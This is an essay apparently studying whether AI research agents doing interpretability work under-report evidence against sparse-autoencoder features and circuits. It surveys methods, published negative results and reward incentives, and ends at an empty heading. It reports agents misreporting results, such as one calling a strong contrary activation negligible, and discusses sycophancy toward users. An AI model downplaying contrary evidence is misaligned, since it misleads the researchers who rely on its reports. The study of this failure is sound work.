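# Whether AI agents doing interpretability research will under-report evidence against features and circuits

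## Features, circuits and the agents that study them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Most current work concerns language models, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the modern programme to work from 2020 that described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. In early studies, researchers examined individual neurons by hand and wrote down what they saw. They have since begun to pass the work to research agents, which are language models that plan experiments, run them with tools, read the results and write reports.

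The agent produces an explanation, which is a claim about what some part of the network does, stated so that its predictions can be tested. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for such claims to be falsifiable. That standard does little good if the agent testing a claim tends to under-report the results against it.

### From an activation to a list of features

At each layer, a language model represents a token as an activation, which is a list of numbers that the later layers work on. Individual numbers in the list don't match concepts that a person would recognise, which makes them hard to interpret. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) attributes this to many features overlapping in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set.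 The full set is the SAE's dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature.

Take an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the encoder and the decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies $\sigma$, which in the simplest designs turns every negative number into zero. The result, $f(x)$, is a list of $m$ strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), adds up the products and adds a second offset. Training pushes down the reconstruction error and the total strength in use at the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues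 (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a penalty of this kind, which in its basic form reads

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity counts.

As a toy example, suppose an activation has two numbers and there are three features. Let their directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with the labels "Portuguese", "recipes" and "Portuguese recipes". Let the encoder's rows be $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$, its offsets 0, 0 and −16, and the decoder's offset zero. A recipe written in Portuguese produces the activation $(3, 4)$. The encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, and $\sigma$ turns these into the strengths 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which matches the original activation exactly.

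The strengths 3, 4 and 0 would have rebuilt the activation just as well. Training selects the sparse list only because the objective penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 5 for the sparse list and 7 for this one. As a result, the "Portuguese" feature is at zero even though the text is Portuguese.

A person or a language model labels a feature after training, usually by looking at texts on which the feature is active. A labelling score can then measure how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* dictionaries that each hold 131,072 features for one layer of one model. The number of features is a large part of the case for automation.

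### What a circuit claim says, and how to test it

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that, according to the people or agents proposing it, carries out a particular behaviour. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs, which transform the information at a single position. The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The researchers thus claimed both that these heads together reproduce the behaviour and that each class has the role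 its name suggests.

Activation patching tests such claims by intervening on the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which are enough to restore it.

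Ablation is a related but cruder method, in which the experimenter replaces a component's activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report an example from an agent system of the same name. Zeroing one attention head in Pythia-1B lowered the model's accuracy at reporting another person's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34, while a measure of its general text prediction barely changed.

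To test a whole circuit, the experimenter ablates everything outside it and checks how much of the behaviour survives. For the Mary-and-John sentences the usual measure compares logits, the raw scores a model gives to candidate next tokens. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it as

$$\frac{F(x)_{correct} - F(x)_{incorrect}}{M(x)_{correct} - M(x)_{incorrect}} \times 100$$

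where $M$ is the full model and $F$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. A score of 100% means that the circuit alone prefers the right name by the same margin as the full model.

A weak effect in one of these tests does not necessarily refute the hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the loss. Ablating an important head can therefore produce only a modest drop, and an experimenter has to know about backup heads to interpret it correctly.

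### One cycle of a research agent

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and had it explain the components of six published circuits, one component at a time. The agent starts with 20 example sentences and some ready-made measurements. In each cycle it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments, stating the purpose of each. Outside software runs the experiments and returns the output. On average the agent needed 4.5 cycles and 14.2 tool calls per component.

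In one published run, an agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the original account. The first measurements showed the head attending from the final "to" to whichever person was not doing the giving. The agent's five hypotheses included ones that tied the head to acts of giving, to any "other person" in the sentence, or only to the position of the names. To tell these apart, the agent replaced giving with talking and listening, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It also patched the head. The final report described the head as picking out human recipients, but not companies or celestial bodies, and reported that ablating it lowered the right answer's probability by 0.08 to 0.16.

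The run is better as an illustration of how agents do this work than as evidence that they can discover circuits, because Claude Opus 4.1 could also list this circuit's heads and their roles from memory. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) raises the same worry about well-known circuits. It finds that agents can produce useful explanations and that no underlying model is consistently the best.

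Haklay and colleagues instruct the agent to look for experiments that "refine or falsify" its hypotheses, but the only endpoint they give it is a unified hypothesis about the component's role. The next stage groups components by function without running any experiments. It uses the agent's descriptions and summaries of the evidence, so any counterexample the agent leaves out of them will also be missing from all the work that relies on them.

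*Mechanist* uses a separate verification agent to check each result and to test supported conclusions again with other methods, datasets or models. If a finding is not reliable and robust, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment until the finding passes or the budget runs out. The extra tests should catch some false explanations, but after revision a failed hypothesis may be recorded only as an early draft of the one that replaced it.

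### What a refutation can count against

A refutation is evidence that an explanation, a circuit or the whole approach is wrong. Refuting the approach would invalidate far more findings than refuting a single explanation or circuit.

Refuting a single feature's label does the least damage, because the feature remains usable under a better label and the rest of the dictionary is unaffected. Tan and colleagues asked ten agent configurations to find the feature in a dictionary that best represented a given concept. For "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with a strength of 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat. It then tried "Copycat killer", where the strength rose to 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", where it was still 24.54. The feature was tracking the letters rather than the animal. Opus 5 replaced it with another feature that scored 30.96, 1.27 and 0.00 on the same three tests.

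The Mary-and-John case also provides evidence against a circuit. The circuit scored 87% in the original test. Miller and colleagues made seemingly minor changes to the ablation, such as cutting connections between heads instead of whole heads, or substituting activations from one altered sentence instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the discoverers' specification of the circuit had a median score well above 100%, which means that components outside the circuit normally suppress the right answer. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence. These results count against the claim that this particular set of 26 heads reproduces the model's computation, but they don't show that the heads are irrelevant to the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that such a claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the ablation.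 Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already found that the choice of metric and method could change the interpretation.

The decomposition is the general claim that a network's computation divides into features and circuits of this kind. Evidence against it can stand even when every label in a dictionary passes its tests. Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and gets two different sets of features. If features were the network's own units, the two dictionaries should largely agree. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known problems of SAEs, and the next section covers the published findings. The instability is not decisive by itself, since each dictionary could have captured part of a larger true set. But an agent given one fixed dictionary and told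 to return one feature from it, as in *SAEScientist-Bench*, will never come across this kind of evidence.

### Missed and unreported refutations

An agent misses a refutation when it does not run a feasible test that would have produced one, or when it runs the test but does not recognise the result. In the search for a "Portuguese" feature in *SAEScientist-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol tested one candidate on a passage about Sunday mornings and measured a strength of 33.83. It then measured zero on a request for a restaurant table and chose a different feature. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted the candidate that Sol had rejected, though testing it on one more Portuguese sentence could have exposed the problem. Opus 5's attempt at the same task is an example of failing to recognise a result. It wrote matched texts in Portuguese and English, measured 3.81 on the Portuguese and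 4.50 on the English, and still submitted the feature as Portuguese.

An unreported refutation is evidence against a claim that appears in the agent's results but that its report omits or plays down. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested its preferred candidate on the history of a patient with no symptoms. The feature's activation reached 70.25, but in its report the agent called this response negligible and recommended the feature. Tan and colleagues class the case as a misinterpretation, which it may well be. It still counts as an unreported refutation, because the definition does not depend on intent and someone who reads only the report is equally misled either way.

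These cases show that refutations get lost, but they don't establish a bias, because a careless agent might lose supporting results just as often. Agents also uncover refutations. Opus 5 did so with the cat feature, and Haklay and colleagues' agent failed to find the expected pattern in a head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

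The question is therefore comparative: is a result less likely to be obtained and reported when it counts against the explanation than when it supports it? Take a test that the agent could feasibly run. Let $o_-$ be the probability that the agent runs it and recognises what the result means, given that the result goes against the explanation, and let $r_-$ be the probability that it then reports the result accurately. Let $o_+$ and $r_+$ be the same probabilities for a supporting result. The agent under-reports refutations if

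$$o_-\,r_- < o_+\,r_+$$

Researchers cannot tell from a long run of favourable reports whether agents under-report contrary evidence, because the explanations might be right. To find out, researchers need cases where someone knows independently what the tests would show.

Splitting the probability in two also shows why fixing only the testing or only the reporting is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent obtains 80% of supporting results and 60% of opposing ones, then reports 95% of the supporting results it obtains and 70% of the opposing ones. Readers would see 76% of supporting results and 42% of opposing ones. If the agent reported both kinds at 95%, the 42% would rise to 57%. If it instead obtained both kinds at 80% and kept its original reporting rates, the 42% would rise to 56%. Either change alone leaves a gap of about 20 percentage points.

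These failures need different fixes. If an agent omits a refutation from its report or misreads a result, the evidence is still in its logs, and a second reader can find it by comparing the logs with the report, without running anything. GLM-5.2's 70.25, for example, can be found this way. If the agent never ran the test, the logs contain no result to find. Three agents submitted a "Portuguese" feature that does not activate on a restaurant request, and someone has to think of trying such a request to discover this. Either the agent must have a reason to look for such cases or another party must supply them.

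## Published evidence against sparse features and circuits

Interpretability researchers have published several refutations of their own field's methods, most of them since the start of 2025. Some are evidence against the labels given to features, others against whole dictionaries or circuits. They show how much work a refutation can take, and they are part of the literature that research agents draw on.

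### Comparisons with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. SAE developers have mostly relied on substitute measures, such as how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructs the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a dictionary of real concepts should also help with a practical task. They chose probing, which means training a small classifier to predict something about a text from the model's activations, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, but their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

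The researchers assembled 113 datasets and used five standard classifiers on the raw activations as baselines. For each dataset, they picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its score on unseen test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options, to measure what SAEs add for someone who already has the other tools. With plentiful data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in ways that should have favoured a short list of meaningful features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, skewed the classes, flipped up to half of the labels and tested on text of a different kind. SAE probes had no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

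A feature's label can be accurate in one language and fail in another. The researchers scored a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and it was not active at all on the French phrase for "living room".

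In this study, SAE probes lost more than half of an apparent advantage once the baseline could also use the whole text. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes read only the last token and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they switched to the highest strength across the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that could also draw on the whole text, and the figure fell to 8.7%.

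In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels write that this happened several times. Promising results for SAEs "initially tricked" them, and the gains disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline. They add that they had wanted SAEs to win. A researcher who stopped at 19.6% would have had an accurate number and a favourable paper, with no evidence against either in the logs.

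Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result in a 2025 forum post. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). The training set included four jailbreaks, and the test set included two others. Both sets also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous prompt.

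An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected a short list of features to transfer better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, and the team decided to make SAE research a lower priority. It also reported that the SAEs had been useful for finding accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe.

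Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for steering a model, which means making it bring a chosen concept into its answers. They drew 500 concepts for each layer they studied from the published labels of SAE features. To steer with an SAE, they added the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. A second language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

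$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so fluent text that ignores the concept gets a zero. Asking for the concept in a prompt averaged 0.894. LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of extra weights, averaged 0.615, and SAEs averaged 0.165. Even a method that needs very little compute did better than SAEs, averaging 0.239. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers with the difference.

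### What a lost comparison counts against

*AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the result depends heavily on the labels. The SAE feature with the matching published label had an average AUC of 0.695, against 0.942 for the difference between averages. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled training texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the average AUC rose to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a good detector, but it was often not the feature whose label named the concept. This refutes many labels but is much weaker evidence against the features themselves. The higher score is still only a modest success for the features, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where the average score was 0.157.

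In their rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) build on the same weakness. They labelled features by matching their activity to users' tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs. On several forums, these features steered the model about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. When they tested 100 random features using the published labels, the results were largely consistent with *AxBench*'s. They therefore reproduced the failure and traced much of it to how the features had been labelled and selected.

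The comparison is uneven because the 50 best matches should do better than a random sample of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed when outputs were scored only on whether the concept was present. Their results overturn the impression that SAE features are nearly useless for steering, but Wu and colleagues' main finding, that prompting works better, still stands.

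Sam Marks, a co-author of one of the SAE benchmarks discussed below, raised a different objection, about what the probing studies test. He argued in a comment that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe to generalise. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post gave two reasons why it might not. The researchers had used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent the relevant concept in a simple form at that layer. A complex concept may also be a combination of many features, in which case an ordinary probe can use all of them but a probe limited to 16 cannot. The reply conceded that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features, but maintained that they count against SAEs as practical tools.

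Marks is right that losing to a linear probe is weak evidence against the decomposition. But that objection doesn't apply to one of the DeepMind team's findings. They trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation, with no limit on the number of features, and it still did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. The SAE had lost information about harmful intent that was in the original activation.

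### Evidence about the dictionaries themselves

The instability mentioned in the previous section is more direct evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starting weights. The effect also appeared in three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

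Even at equal sparsity, SAEs trained with the basic sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than did SAEs of a newer kind, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from the training method, and some may remain even if the network really does have sparse features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. Because the features were known to exist, this result is evidence against SAEs as a tool for finding features, but it does not settle whether language models have them.

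*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that good reconstruction is a poor guide to good features in real models. It evaluated more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight measures, including practical tasks such as removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Gains on the usual proxy metrics did not reliably carry over to practical performance. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, had a slightly worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than its rivals but was substantially better at keeping distinct concepts in distinct features.

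One of the eight measures concerns feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one, as "Portuguese recipes" did in place of "Portuguese" in the earlier toy example. Karvonen and colleagues measure this with the first letters of words. They look for words where a probe correctly detects the first letter but the SAE's main feature for that letter is inactive and another feature carries the information. The general feature's label can fit nearly every text on which the feature is active, even though the feature is inactive on an arbitrary set of other texts that the label also fits.

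Karvonen and colleagues also refuted one of their own findings. In December 2024 they reported that the basic SAE design showed less absorption than other designs. In March 2025, after improving how they trained it, they found that it showed the most. They attributed the earlier result to a large share of features that were never active. They put the correction at the top of the original post and left the old text below it.

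The Mary-and-John example showed how much a circuit's score can depend on the choice of ablation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a circuit explanation is unique even when it passes its tests. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that fitted it equally well. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. Even so, an agent that shows that its circuit reproduces a behaviour has not ruled out other circuits that would also reproduce it.

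### Why counting refutations does not reveal the missing ones

The table lists the origin of the main works on SAEs. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML are among the field's leading venues.

| Work | Where it appeared | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | ICML 2025 proceedings | Two lead authors at MIT, with Max Tegmark and two members of the DeepMind team |
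| Smith and colleagues | Forum post, 2025 | Google DeepMind's interpretability team |
| Wu and colleagues | Preprint, January 2025 | Stanford University and the Pr(AI)²R Group |
| Paulo and Belrose | Preprint, January 2025; ICLR 2026 | Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Online post, December 2024; ICML 2025 proceedings | Fifteen authors, including Sam Marks and Neel Nanda |
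| Jørgensen and Hansen | Preprint, May 2026 | Technical University of Denmark |

Negative results about SAEs do get published, including at leading conferences. Some of the critics had a stake in the method. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind post and the probing study, had helped build the public collection of SAEs that those studies used. The forum's editors promoted the DeepMind post, citing its negative results as one reason.

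We can't tell from these papers how many refutations went unpublished. Six published refutations could be all that researchers obtained, or six out of sixty. The published cases show that $r_-$, the previous section's notation for the probability of reporting a contrary result, is above zero. Estimating it would require knowing how many contrary results researchers obtained in total, and detecting a bias would also require the total for favourable results.

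The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. A team that tests 113 datasets or 200 SAEs has a substantial paper whatever it finds. Someone who finds that one feature has the wrong label, or that one circuit fails on longer sentences, doesn't have enough for a conference paper. A research agent mostly produces small refutations of this kind.

There are hints that some results are under-reported. In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had found SAEs unhelpful on a practical task, which they called surprisingly few given the amount of work on SAEs. Researchers may have withheld such results, but it is equally possible that few had compared SAEs with a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues write that they did not consider their material a good fit for a paper, so without the forum they might not have shared it outside the company. In the discussion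 below their post, another researcher recalled comparing steering and probing methods in 2023. The results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and in hindsight the researcher thought they had deserved more attention.

Measuring how many null results go unreported requires a list of studies compiled before their results were known. The social sciences have such a list from TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments for many researchers. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used it to track what became of the experiments. According to figures cited in *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), the publication rate was 40 percentage points higher for strong results than for null ones, and the share that researchers wrote up at all was 60 points higher. Many null results were therefore lost before any journal saw them. There appears to be no comparable count for interpretability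 or for machine learning as a whole, and the social-science figures can't be assumed to apply there.

### A track for refutations

In a 2025 position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences sometimes accept, and even highlight, misleading or incorrect papers and have no robust way to correct them afterwards. The track they propose would give researchers a reputable place to challenge earlier work. The paper discusses how reviewers should judge such submissions and includes a sample critique of a paper that ICLR had selected for an oral presentation.

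The record on SAEs supports only part of the case for a special track. ICML accepted papers by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues without one, so large negative studies can already be published. A track would matter more for narrower critiques of a single published claim, which reviewers might otherwise reject as too small or as lacking a new method. It could also give researchers more reason to write such critiques, and the TESS figures suggest that most missing results are never written up.

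Correcting earlier papers would do little to reveal refutations that arise within a project. If an agent proposes five hypotheses about an attention head and its experiments rule out four, those four were never published, so there is no paper to correct, and readers will learn of them only if the agent reports them.

### The record that agents inherit

Research agents take in the published record twice, once when developers train the underlying language model and again when the agent searches the literature during a project. Chauhan argues that this record makes hypotheses look more successful than they are, and defines a null-result gap to express by how much. Let $L$ be the set of hypotheses in the literature available to an agent, and $T$ the set of hypotheses that are true or that replicate. Let $C(h) = 1$ mean that the literature presents hypothesis $h$ as successful. The gap is then

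$$\Delta = \Pr[C(h) = 1 \mid h \in L] - \Pr[h \in T \mid h \in L]$$

The first term is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, and the second is the share that deserve to be. In Chauhan's psychology example, the second term is 0.36, because about 36% of 100 studies replicated in a large project by the Open Science Collaboration. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, as the example supposes, the gap is $0.92 - 0.36 = 0.56$. The 36% comes from a real test, but of 100 chosen studies, and a failed replication does not always mean that the original claim was false. Chauhan treats the gap, and rougher estimates of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, as orders of magnitude.

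The paper's second step concerns what an agent does with such a literature. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it, partly because authors often leave negative findings out of their abstracts. The language model may then turn mixed evidence into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer may prefer the more fluent and novel claim. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier and calls their product the amplification index:

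$$A_\Delta = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \alpha_3 = 1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

These multipliers are assumptions informed by findings in neighbouring fields, and Chauhan says they are not direct measurements of a working system. The 1.4 for retrieval, for instance, is partly motivated by the TESS figures, which concern what people published rather than what a search engine returned. The 1.3 for summarising draws on a study in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of their summaries.

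Chauhan also points out that lower multipliers still give an index above 1, such as 1.52 for 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1. That adds no support, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can never fall below 1. A pipeline that searched for failed replications and corrected the bias would need a multiplier below 1, which the definition excludes. The paper also uses the index's symbol for the product of the index and the gap, which is about 1.22 for psychology. This product can't be read as the size of the gap after amplification, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

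A plausible mechanism remains, and the history of SAEs suggests how it could work in interpretability. An agent limited to literature up to December 2024 would have found many papers on improving SAEs and very few that tested them against strong baselines on practical tasks. An agent that searched only conference proceedings a year later would have found the probing study but not the DeepMind post. The bias can also work against SAEs. An agent that had read *AxBench* but not Jørgensen and Hansen's reply would probably be too pessimistic about steering with SAE features.

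Chauhan does not estimate the gap for interpretability, and nobody else appears to have done so. The first term, the share of published claims about features and circuits that papers present as successful, would be fairly easy to estimate from a sample. Someone would then have to retest the same claims to find the second term, the share that hold up. For a circuit like the Mary-and-John one, the result would depend on which ablation they chose.

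## How rewards can favour an explanation over a refutation

The literature influences what an agent expects to find, and rewards can influence whether it looks for contrary evidence and reports it. Researchers use "reward" to mean the signal that trained the language model, the score a research system uses to keep or drop candidate results, or acceptance of the finished work by a reviewer or user. All three can act on the same agent, but they differ in how much they reward a well-supported refutation.

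### The signal that trained the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Related methods train on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Researchers have trained some language models specifically to explain features or activations. The scoring rules used to train these models are public, so readers can check whether a refutation can receive any reward.

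He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to label SAE features. The model writes several candidate labels for a feature. For each label, a second model writes a set of texts $T$ that fit it, and the language model under study reads them. The label's score is

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T} a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The highest-scoring label becomes the preferred half of a training pair, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected half. Contrary evidence therefore does some work here, because a fluent label that fails to activate the feature can serve as an example of what not to write. The method also improved the labels. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a measure of how well a label guides another model to write activating texts rose from 21.03 for the standard public labels to 46.13.

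The score, however, is the maximum activation across texts, so one strongly activating text is enough for a high score, and texts that fit the label but leave the feature inactive don't lower it. The "Portuguese" candidate that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected would therefore keep its high score despite failing on a second text. He et al. also drop a feature from the preference data if none of its candidate labels reaches an activation threshold. This gives cleaner training pairs, but it means that "no label fits this feature" is never the preferred answer.

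Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA uses two models instead of a dictionary. The first, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The verbaliser's reward rises with the accuracy of the rebuilt activation (*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026), and a further term penalises the verbaliser for moving away from its initial writing style (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). A false detail in the description does not lower the reward unless it makes the rebuilt activation less accurate or changes the style.

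Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether this matters, using the NLA's own second model as the judge. Correct descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions that differed in one false claim, they won only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points). The paper is a draft about a single trained NLA, and Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was correct.

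Other training rewards put more weight on accuracy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 provides one reward by checking an explanation's claims against the text and scoring it from 1 to 9. The rubric ranks a short explanation with no errors above a detailed one with some. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well someone else could use it to predict the model's behaviour. Either rule could reward a correct statement of where an explanation stops working, but would give little reward for finding only that an earlier explanation was wrong, because that finding predicts little by itself.

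Research agents mostly run on general-purpose models, and developers rarely publish all the rewards used to train them. *You and Your Research Agent*, by Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research with agents, points to a likely gap in those rewards. It explains that an agent writing software can run the tests and keep working until they pass, but research has no such verifiable reward, and so no clear point at which to stop and accept a null result. An agent that has learned to keep going until the tests pass might treat a refuted hypothesis as a bug to fix, though nobody appears to have traced the habit to this kind of training.

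### The score that keeps or drops candidates

Many research systems try several approaches and then choose one to develop or write up. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined how two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make this choice. Both systems do machine-learning research, so the evidence applies to interpretability only by analogy.

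The researchers took five candidate results from each of 20 projects, choosing candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. In a second version, they swapped the test results so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system chose ten times per project from each version. Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time in the original version and 43.5% after the swap. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in the original version, but picked it 49.0% of the time after the swap.

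When a method does well in development but fails on new data, it has in effect been refuted, and both systems became much less likely to pick such a method. This is a sensible way to find a method that works, but it is misleading to report the chosen method's test result as though it were the only attempt, because the best of five results will usually overstate how good the method is.

The same thing can happen in interpretability if a system writes ten labels for a feature and keeps the one with the highest labelling score. The nine failures indicate how hard the feature was to label and how much the search might have inflated the winning score. But a failed label counts only as a low score, so the system will not select a refutation, however strong the evidence for it. Chauhan makes the more general point that automated reviewers inside research systems decide which hypotheses enter the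 next cycle, so a system can lose any quality that its reviewer does not score, such as coverage of null results.

### Acceptance by a reviewer or user

ICML has accepted large negative studies of SAEs, as the previous section described. Smaller ones face the ordinary obstacles that *Reproducibility* (2025) lists: reviewers reject negative results, writing them up takes time away from other work, and few people cite them.

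Reviewers mostly see a manuscript, so they reward what it can show. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites BadScientist, an adversarial study in which agents wrote papers without running real experiments. Some language-model reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some also raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance, so a reviewer that notices a problem may not act on it.

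Automated reviewing is already common enough for this to matter. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detection company flagged 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. It also argues that reviewers trained on a mostly positive literature may not recognise flawed work, but it only proposes an experiment to test this. A user who asked for an explanation can exert similar pressure by being pleased to get one, which can encourage sycophancy.

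### When misreporting pays

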